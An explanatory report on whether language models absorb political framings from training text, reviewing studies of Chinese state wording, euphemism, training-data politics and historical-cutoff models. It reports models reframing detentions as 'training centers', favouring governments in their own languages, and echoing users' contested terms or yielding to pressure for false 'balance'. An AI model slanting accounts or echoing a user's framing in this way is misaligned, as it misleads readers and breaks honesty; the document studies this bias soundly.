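# Whether language models absorb prevailing social framings and ideologies without explicit rules

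## What it means for a model to absorb a framing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of existing text. In that text, supporters and opponents of a contested matter, such as a border policy or a war, use different terms for it, and a model that describes it has to use somebody's terms. Some developers write down which words they want. In many other cases nobody appears to have given an instruction, but the answers still lean one way with some regularity. One possible cause is absorption, in which a model takes on a framing or an ideology from regularities in its training data, without a rule that states it.

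In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave politically sensitive photographs to nine models that can process images, seven of them from Chinese developers. In most trials, they asked only for a description. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B described a detention facility as a "training center". A column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue was described as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Both descriptions match the Chinese government's account, although the prompts did not request it.

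Yang and colleagues counted such answers separately from refusals, in which a model declines to give a substantive answer. Across the 21,708 trials, 10.9% of answers advanced the official account and 4.1% were refusals. The 10.9% is rough because another language model did the scoring, and three human experts who labelled a sample of 200 answers often disagreed about which ones counted. It is more likely too low than too high, since the scoring model missed over half of the cases that most of the experts marked. The general term for this kind of answer is reframing, which means giving a substantive answer that presents the matter in a favoured light, with no sign that anything was left out.

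### Framing, euphemism and ideology

A framing is a choice of words and emphasis that presents a matter in one light rather than another. The simplest kind swaps a single word. A euphemism is a milder word used in place of a harsher one for the same thing, and a dysphemism is the harsher word. *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* gives the examples of saying that a firm “lets employees go” or that people “pass away”.

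Contested terms in politics are two or more names for the same thing, each associated with a political side. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and adds that the two names may not mean exactly the same thing, because each can carry its own presuppositions. A state can also have its own name for an event. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) compares two accounts of China's 1979 war with Vietnam, which is a "ground offensive" in one and a "self-defensive counterattack" in the official Chinese version.

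Emphasis can frame an issue even without distinctive vocabulary. *Frankly Speaking* (2026), a study of how members of the US Congress communicate, found that both parties use the same administrative vocabulary for elections, but Democrats pair it with polling places and early voting, and Republicans with proof of citizenship and the removal of noncitizens. Models' answers show the same kind of difference. In one example from *Poli-Bias* (2026), a model gave two legal analyses of the same abuse of children, with the roles of Armenia and Azerbaijan swapped. Only the answer with Azerbaijan as the aggressor discussed genocide, and it gave the subject a full section.

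An ideology is broader than a framing because it is a set of political and moral views that tend to occur together, so that one view predicts the others. A model that always said "undocumented" but had no consistent position on taxes or policing would have absorbed only a framing.

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested 1,906 US residents to see how much a single word can matter. Participants read short statements about what somebody had done, worded with either a mild term or a harsh one: "enhanced interrogation" or "torture", work at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". According to Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, two of the four studies asked how far participants agreed with the action and whether the statement was true, deceptive or a lie, and another asked about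 the speaker's character. The last study gave some participants the facts of the event as well.

The mild term made people judge the act more favourably. Details weakened the effect without removing it. Participants also rated both versions as largely truthful and distinct from lies. This finding matters most for language models, because a check for false statements would pass either wording. Walker pointed out two limits of the experiment. The people and events were fictional, and the statements had no known source, so participants could not allow for a speaker's interests, as they might with a politician or a newspaper. Later studies found the same main effect. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026), 38 participants rated the same misdeeds in two wordings and judged them less severe when they were described with euphemisms.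 The paper also cites a series of studies with 3,081 participants in which a euphemism still influenced judgements after an accurate description of the wrongdoing.

Plainer words are sometimes available, but readers do not necessarily prefer them. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) compared partisan phrases such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" with a drier description of the same change, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Partisans found speakers who used their own side's phrase more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used the dry one.

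### How a regularity in text becomes a habit of speech

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next.

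An invented example shows what this does to contested terms. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence 70% of the texts continue with "undocumented" and 30% with "illegal". The standard penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "undocumented" the probability p and "illegal" the rest, its average penalty is

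−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, and no person has to decide anything about immigration for this to happen. What the reader then sees depends on how the software picks tokens from the probabilities. A random draw yields "undocumented" seven times in ten. A setting that always takes the likeliest token yields it every time, so a 70% majority in the text becomes unanimity in the answers.

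The relevant proportions are those for the context at hand, which includes the language of the question. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of models under Russian disinformation, predicts that the Russian, Ukrainian and English text that models learn from will represent the same history in systematically different ways. Yang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The official Chinese account appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and the rate was higher in Chinese for all nine models, including the two from outside China.

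A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and is poor at following requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of example answers that people have written or selected. Next comes preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the model is trained to give more of the higher-rated kind, often using a reward model that predicts the ratings. Either step can raise or lower the 70% in the example. If raters resemble the partisans in Walker's experiments, they will tend to reward their own side's phrases, and the model will shift towards those phrases even though nobody wrote a rule about terminology. The result is learned conformity, in which a model answers fluently in a prevailing framing because training made those answers the most likely.

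Some evidence suggests that both stages contribute. Rozado (2025) found in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that base models and finished assistants both leaned towards the vocabulary of Democrats in the US Congress, though the base models leaned much less. But base models often write incoherently, and Rozado notes that this alone could make their lean look weaker than it is.

### Where a rule can sit

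An explicit rule is a written instruction about what to say. The phrase "without explicit rules" is ambiguous because people can introduce such an instruction at different stages of building or using a model.

An explicit rule can reach a model while it is in use, through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that developers may place before the user's conversation. A line there about terminology would affect every answer. Researchers can largely rule this out by running a downloadable model themselves and asking it a neutral question. Written rules that a developer applied during training are much harder to rule out. For example, another model may have graded the answers against a document of principles, which leaves no trace in the conversation. A rule can also reach the model through the guidelines that companies give their human raters. A sentence in those guidelines about the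 proper name for a territory would shape thousands of ratings.

A company could write a one-page guide saying that "training center" is the correct name for a certain kind of building, have contractors write five thousand answers that follow it, give raters the same page, and release the finished model with an empty system prompt. An outsider who inspected a conversation with the model would find no instruction, but could not conclude from this that the model absorbed the phrase from the web.

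The Chinese models may be an example of this. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the distinctive political answers of Chinese text models to those regulations. A test with neutral prompts cannot show whether the companies turned the regulations into training examples or rating guidelines.

Rules can also bind the people who write the text a model learns from. In 2022 Russia banned media outlets from using the words "war" and "invasion", according to an AFP report that *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) cites. One article in the news collection behind *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025) reports what President Putin said Russia must do to win the "special operation", and it uses that phrase without quotation marks. A model that learned the phrase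 from such articles would have absorbed it without any rule for the model or its raters, though the pattern in the text would still be partly due to censorship.

### Whose framing prevails

"Prevailing" has at least four meanings in this debate: what most people think, what appears most often in text, what editors and other professionals write, and what the developer prefers. A model can match one of them and contradict the rest.

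Text represents public opinion poorly because some people write far more than most, old pages stay in the collection after views have changed, and English supplies far more text than its share of the world's speakers would suggest. *Same question, different history* (2026), which asked models who deserves credit for famous inventions, shows how this can affect their answers. On insulin, 23.6% of answers named only one claimant. Disputes with many such answers tended to involve a claimant who dominates English-language accounts, in this case Frederick Banting, and a less celebrated rival from elsewhere, here Nicolae Paulescu. The dominance of English in the text is enough to explain this pattern, whether or not most people worldwide credit Banting.

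Opinion within one country can also differ from the models' usual wording. In a Hoover Institution study, 10,007 US respondents compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. Perceived slant depends on the reader's own political views, and other measures give different results. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models' news summaries collapsed towards centrist framing.

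Professionals follow house styles, sources and sometimes laws, and their wording varies. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ScheerPost (2026) criticised major US newspapers for calling the event a "capture" while Venezuelan officials called it a kidnapping. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), in the journalism review CJR, also used "capture". *US military used Anthropic’s AI model Claude in Venezuela raid, report says* (Christou, 2026), in the Guardian, described an operation "to kidnap" Maduro. A model that relies on news text will adopt whichever term is more common in the outlets its developer collected, which may not be the term that the public or the developer uses.

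Developers answer to regulators, customers and advertisers, so they may favour a cautious phrase that is rare in both speech and journalism. When a model regularly produces such a phrase, post-training or a written rule is a more likely source than the phrase's frequency in text.

### Explanations that compete

A model may have absorbed a framing from pretraining text, but the framing could also result from post-training, a written rule, refusal, or agreement with the user, or the model may use the usual wording because it is more accurate. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer.

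Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of deliberate alignment from those of training text, which is hard to do. They reasoned that a general difference in training text would affect all subjects alike. But the Chinese models advanced the official account more often than the other models did, by 12.5 percentage points on sensitive images and 3.2 points on harmless ones. The researchers take this gap as a sign of deliberate alignment with state policy, though they concede that their design cannot establish a cause. The selective censorship of Chinese media weakens their argument, because a model that only imitated censored text would also deviate mostly on sensitive subjects.

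A partial refusal, in which a model answers a question but avoids the dangerous part, can look from the outside like a framing that leaves that part out. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes this problem in stories about Israelis and Palestinians by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The stories treated the conflict as a matter of individuals. Words such as "terrorist" and "Hamas" may have been filtered out of the training data, or later training may have suppressed them, and the stories alone could not show which.

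A model may seem to have absorbed a framing when it is only agreeing with the user, whose question can itself be framed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put matched questions to ten models and changed only the contested term. The change reversed which side of the issue the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones. A model that echoes its user has no fixed framing to explain, so tests of absorption need questions that avoid both sides' terms. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked whether the war in Ukraine is "a special operation of Russia". ChatGPT and DeepSeek both discussed the term, but this is weak evidence of what they would have written if the question had not included it. The echoing may also be learned from training text. Pages that use the term "illegal immigrants" tend to go on to favour stricter policy, and a model that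 predicts text well would continue the same way. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues mention both this mechanism and a learned habit of pleasing users, but their experiment does not show which is responsible.

A model may use a common framing because it is accurate, which critics of chatbots easily forget. In *Echoes of Power*, ChatGPT called the war an invasion and pointed to the United Nations, and a defender can say that the word is common because it is correct. Where courts or good records have settled a matter, looking for a midpoint between two vocabularies can introduce an error. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested cases in which international courts had already assigned responsibility and users pressed for "balance". Five of nine model configurations failed in 80 to 100% of these cases.

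But accuracy cannot explain every pattern. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) compared how four models wrote about the war in Ukraine with what they forecast. The models used between 6.7 and 14.1 words of success for every word of failure when writing about Russia, and at most 2.5 when writing about Ukraine. The model with the highest ratio for Russia had training data that already covered the outcomes, and it mostly predicted, correctly, that Russia would not capture the places in question.

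## What the training text contains and how closely models follow it

If models absorb framings from text, the lean in their answers should also appear in their training text. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most companies keep their training text secret. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training text is public. The three collections do not overlap, so a lean that appears in all of them cannot come from a single shared dataset.

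### Counting left and right

The largest collection is about four terabytes, too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples using reservoir sampling. To draw a sample of N documents, a program reads through the collection once and keeps the first N. After that, it admits the i-th document with probability N/i, replacing a randomly chosen document from the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection. N was 500,000 for OLMo 3's main pretraining set and 200,000 for most of the others. The researchers excluded code, mathematics and text that was not in English.

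Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were instructed to consider policy positions, one-sided coverage and contested terms, such as "death tax" and "pro-life" on the right and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" on the left. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label applied. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label applied. The neutral label covered both non-political text and balanced or centrist political text.

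Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six sets that Ceron and colleagues sampled.

| Training set | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
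| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Documents with a political lean made up 5.4% of OLMo 3's pretraining text on average and 2.5% of its post-training text, but those in the post-training text were far more one-sided. They are also harder to interpret. Words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful" are typical of one common topic among them, so some of these documents are probably examples meant to teach a model to speak carefully about groups of people. Whoever wrote or selected them may have followed written guidelines. The pretraining ratios are better evidence on whether models absorb framings without explicit rules, since hardly anyone wrote those web pages to instruct a model.

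Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both covered the federal government, climate and China, but minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing were more typical of the left-leaning ones, and taxation, gun laws and Christianity of the right-leaning ones. A model's lean could therefore differ by topic.

The two labelling models missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher than the table shows. On 2,923 US news articles that human readers had already rated, the models together identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from OLMo 3's training text, they identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

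Neutral documents mislabelled as political are a more awkward problem. About 39% of the news articles in the test were neutral, compared with roughly 94% of the pretraining documents. If 3% of the neutral pretraining documents were mislabelled, they would make up nearly half of the documents labelled political. The test on 145 training documents cannot rule this out, because it included no neutral ones.

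The researchers therefore made a second estimate from web addresses. They took 94 of the most visited US news outlets, classified each as left- or right-leaning based on its articles, and looked for their pages in three of the pretraining sets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. Across the three sets, the left-leaning share was about four to six times the right-leaning share. This supports the direction of the first result, though the list included 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. The imbalance may reflect which news sites are large and easy to copy, without any political choice by a developer.

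### From positions in the text to positions in the answers

To compare the text with the models, the researchers used eight policy positions. The left usually supports four of them: a larger welfare state, more environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. The right usually supports the other four, which are free-market economics, law and order, tight public finances and restrictive migration policy. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each position. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the score for the text is

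(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 to 1. In the sample from Falcon 2's training text, 2,044 documents supported a liberal society and 641 opposed it, for a score of 0.52. On restrictive migration policy the counts were 234 and 280, which gives −0.09.

The researchers determined the models' positions from their answers to 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. The statements came from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. The researchers put each statement in six wordings, including a negated one, combined each wording with twelve instructions, and collected thirty answers to each combination. They averaged these 2,160 answers per statement into scores between −1 and 1 for the same eight positions.

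Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the two lists of eight scores. A correlation of 1 means the lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The average over seven pairings of a model with a training set was 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every stage, including 0.92 for the base model and its main pretraining set. Post-training therefore seems to have kept an existing pattern, although only OLMo 3 had public data for every stage.

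Pythia matched its training text less closely. The correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because the model gave many unusable answers. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy, while its training text leaned slightly against it.

The correlation of 0.88 rests on only eight positions, four left-wing and four right-wing, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range ran from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of positions also makes a high correlation easy to reach. If a text and a model both lean somewhat to the left, the left-wing positions will score high in both lists and the right-wing positions low. That alone yields a strong correlation, even if the model and its text differ on which left-wing positions get the most support.

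The four pretraining sets also resemble each other closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores, so OLMo 3 would presumably have matched Falcon 2's training text nearly as well as its own. A better test of whether each model follows its own training text would need collections with clearly different politics. Correlation also doesn't measure strength, so a model whose positions were all half as strong as those in its text would still score 1.

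Using European statements adds some noise, because "expanded social welfare" can mean free childcare in a European questionnaire and something quite different in an English-language text about American politics. This mismatch is more likely to weaken a real correlation than to create a false one. But it means the result concerns broad political direction and gives little information about specific wording.

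The researchers write that positions in the training data correlate with the positions models take, but they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other. Testing that would require changing the data and measuring how the models' positions respond.

### Tracing official wording into training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, uses six studies to test whether a government that controls its country's media also influences foreign companies' models, which it cannot regulate directly. Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training text or retrain the model without part of it, so the researchers combined several kinds of evidence. They looked for state text in open training data, for signs that commercial models had been trained on it, for its effect on a model they could retrain, and for the same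 effect in commercial models and in other countries. They concede that each result alone has other possible explanations, some of them harmless.

The first study used two collections of what the authors call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping. The authors compared both with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages.

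Two documents counted as a match when the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. This measure is 0 for documents with no sequence in common and 1 for documents with identical counts of every sequence. If two documents each contain 500 different sequences, used once each, a score of 0.2 means that they share 100 of them. Two research assistants read pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source.

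By this measure, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. The rate ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and most shared passages with an official article without reprinting all of it. Blocking the web addresses of Chinese state media would therefore have removed only a small part of this wording. The rest had already spread to other websites, where readers and filters could not easily trace it.

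In their most quoted comparison, the researchers report that state-coordinated text was 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. This figure needs some care because it counts text matching the state's wording anywhere on the web, but only counts Wikipedia pages from Wikipedia's own address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way as for the state's, the ratio fell to about 12.

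An open corpus shows what companies could have used, but a company might have filtered it. In the second study, the researchers therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised official phrases. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the real ones, allowing for small differences. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

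Memorization explains the models' completions of official phrases better than the formulaic style of official language does. In a large sample of web pages, the opening had only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with about 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess. Even so, a model could have learned an official phrase from an unrelated page that repeated it, and reciting a sentence does not mean that the sentence affects the model's answers to other questions.

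### Adding the text to a model

For the third study, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with three kinds of text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
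- general web pages from CulturaX, after removing those that overlapped with state-coordinated media

All versions then received the same fine-tuning on English examples so that they could answer questions. Each version answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama model without the extra pretraining.

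All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country". The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over most to languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and less to English.

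This is causal evidence for Llama 2 13B. Each version started from the same model and went through the same later steps, so the added text must account for the differences between them. No version received a rule about how to describe China. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is a little less secure, because articles matched on a broad topic such as business or local politics can still be about different events.

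The experiment is only suggestive about commercial models. Llama was trained on the state articles at the end of its pretraining, and neural networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier with what they learn later. The researchers advise caution for this reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their plain-language account in Good Authority. The articles also came in one concentrated block, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would be scattered among a vast amount of other text.

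Llama also received far less post-training than a company gives a chatbot before releasing it, only 6,706 simple examples. Just translating those examples into Chinese weakened the effect of the state articles, so a company's more extensive post-training might weaken it further, or might strengthen it.

### The same question in two languages

The experiment yielded a prediction about commercial models. If they have learned from Chinese state media, and such text mainly affects answers in Chinese, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

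In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues first tested this with human judges. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from which language. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce. This rules out the possibility that the model is simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

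In a larger test, language models judged answers to 828 questions about six countries. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The difference evidently persisted in more capable models. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. The favorable answers about Russia and North Korea match what one would expect from Chinese state media, which also defend other authoritarian governments.

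Questions that researchers invent, such as whether a named leader is a dictator, may differ from what people normally ask. The fifth study therefore used 822 real requests to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The difference between the languages remained. In a small sample of ChatGPT requests that brought up Chinese politics, about half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a text for work. A favourable framing in such a text would reach other readers under the user's name.

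These comparisons show how the commercial models behave, but they cannot identify the text responsible. The sixth study looked for the same pattern across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language, so that one country's media would supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

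In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, answers in the local language were about the same or slightly more critical. The pattern broadly held with Spanish as the comparison language and with other measures of media freedom. But this is a correlation across 37 countries, and only ten of them fall into the two least free categories. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from freer ones such as Norway and Denmark in wealth and in how much text they put online, and either could affect a model's answers.

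By the time the paper appeared, companies had replaced most of the models in it. The team's page *Model Audit* reports the same two-language test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

In the original tests, the team sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and they usually lost to substantive ones. A model that refused more often in English could therefore look more favourable in Chinese even if its wording was no different. In the new tests, the team dropped every question that a model had refused in either language, which helps separate refusal from framing. This removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

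The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also show a limit of the method. Its Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons on China because its English answers were already strongly favourable and used the Chinese government's own phrase, "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing answers in two languages misses any framing that a model uses equally in both, and a developer's post-training might produce that kind of framing.

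*Cross-National Audit* repeats the 37-country study with newer models and finds the same relation with press freedom. The models are less comparable here because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. Excluding refusals leaves each model with a somewhat different set of questions, and DeepSeek's set probably lacks the most sensitive ones.

### Culture or state control

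Text in a language reflects its writers' own attitudes and habits as well as government messages. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China than people who write in English, or may be more polite about leaders in general. A model would learn this from pages that no official had influenced, and would then show the same difference between languages that government messages would produce. Waight and colleagues describe separating these two explanations as their main task.

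The researchers' answer rests partly on Llama, which general Chinese web pages changed less than scripted news did. If Chinese text as such were responsible, both should have changed the model equally. It also rests on the comparison of countries. If people everywhere wrote favourably about their own government, answers in Norwegian and Danish should favour those countries' governments too, and they do not. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, so answers in the languages of less free countries are not simply more positive about politics in general. Those answers did favour China to some degree.

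These results are strong evidence against the idea that national loyalty explains everything. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people in less free countries write about authority differently, because those habits would also vary with the press freedom index. In the Llama experiment, the general web pages also made the model more favourable, even after the authors removed pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media. Culture could explain that, but so could censorship, which deletes critical pages without leaving official phrases that a search could find. The authors acknowledge that they measured only some of the state's direct interventions and almost none of the indirect ones.

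However much of the effect comes from culture, the Llama experiment shows that a model can take on a government's framing from text alone. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also shape models' answers in their countries' languages. Measuring how much state media affect a large commercial model would require training it from scratch on different mixtures of text, which the researchers considered too expensive to attempt.

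## Models trained only on text from the past

Retraining a large commercial model is too expensive, but several groups have trained smaller models from scratch using only text published before a certain date. These models come close to a natural experiment because they separate two causes that usually occur together. In a current chatbot, the developer and its raters would often approve of a framing that is common in the training text, so the framing could have come from them or from the text. Text from before the First World War is full of assumptions about women, race and empire that hardly any developer today would want in a product. If a model trained on that text repeats them, the text is the most likely source, because nobody would have written a rule requiring them.

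The separation is not perfect, because laws, editors and publishers decided what reached print in 1900, as they do now.

### The main models

The largest of the three main models is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), it has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. The release also includes a model with the same design and training budget that was trained on modern web text, so researchers can compare two models that differ mainly in their training text.

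*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its training data consists of 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of which come from books in Harvard Library's collections. Because there is so little old text, training went through the data about two and a half times.

Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models that economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained on 80 billion tokens. The models' cutoff dates range from 1913 to 1946. If the 1913 and 1946 models answer the same question differently, the text from the years between is a likely reason.

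### Testing for later text

Collections of old text contain more modern material than their dates suggest, such as library stamps, new introductions and wrongly catalogued volumes. To find out how much of it had reached the models, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a description of every event with its year, and measured how improbable the model found the wording. The measure is called bits per byte:

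bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

L is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the description's tokens. B is the description's length in bytes, and in English one byte is about one character. A 100-byte description with L = 83 scores about 1.2. Models split text into tokens differently, so dividing by bytes makes their scores comparable.

Descriptions of an event should have higher surprisal, meaning they are harder to predict, for a model that was not trained on text about it. TypewriterLM's average surprisal rose from 1.24 for events before its training cutoff to 1.60 for events after it, and talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat from decade to decade, so the rise is not simply because descriptions of recent events are harder to predict.

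An average can hide a few leaks, so the researchers also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. For events after the cutoff, at most 0.9% of any model's answers contained a correct detail that was not in the question. But the models also recalled little about their own period, so they could have been trained on leaked text without revealing it in their answers. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and a correct detail for 34.5% of earlier events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for only 6.2%.

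Some later text still leaked into the training data. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. Its later volumes had passed the date filter because they were also dated 1789.

Neither test measures values. A modern preface might mention no event after 1913 and still describe colonial rule in a modern way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values may have leaked into the model and that their tests would not detect this.

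### How post-training can bring the present back

A historical model needs post-training before it can hold a conversation. The usual methods rely on example answers from modern chatbots or ratings from modern models, and either can introduce present-day habits to a model that had none. The developers of talkie used feedback from a modern model. The developer of GPT-1900, a smaller model with a cutoff of 1900, used answers that modern models had written freely. A tolerant answer from the chat version of such a model may therefore come from its post-training rather than from the historical text.

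Luo and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the words in the training answers. Each answer is based on a passage from before 1913. It may use only words from that passage and from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", apart from small differences in word form and corrections of scanning errors. A program discards every answer that breaks the rule. An answer based on an 1880 passage about railways, for instance, could not contain the word "infrastructure" unless the passage did.

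The researchers made two training sets this way. The smaller one has 1,000 single answers and 30 dialogues, half of them from British parliamentary debates with the original speeches as the answers. The larger one has 287,860 question-and-answer pairs, and a version of the historical model wrote the questions.

Training only on old text keeps out modern vocabulary more reliably than modern judgement. Most of the words needed to argue for or against women voting were in print well before 1913. The process also used modern models. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the 1,000 single answers, and a language model ranked the candidate answers and chose which to keep. If that model preferred passages that a reader today would find reasonable, its choices would reflect modern judgement even though every word was old. People reviewed the questions for modern knowledge, which is easier to spot than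 a modern preference.

### Attitudes in the answers

Yakura and colleagues tested talkie's moral views with 12 old survey questions, rewritten as sentences for the model to complete. Eight came from Gallup polls first run between 1936 and 1969, and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. One sentence began "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". The researchers drew 25 random completions for each sentence, plus one made by always taking the most likely token. They then chose one completion to represent the model, normally one that took the majority's side.

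In the chosen completions, spanking and the death penalty for murder were both justifiable, and a marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On 10 of the 12 items, talkie's answer was the opposite of GPT-5.5's.

That count exaggerates the difference between the two models. The researchers picked contested moral subjects, and drew the General Social Survey questions from those on which American opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they limited it to two verdicts. On spanking and euthanasia, talkie's completions were split between the two sides.

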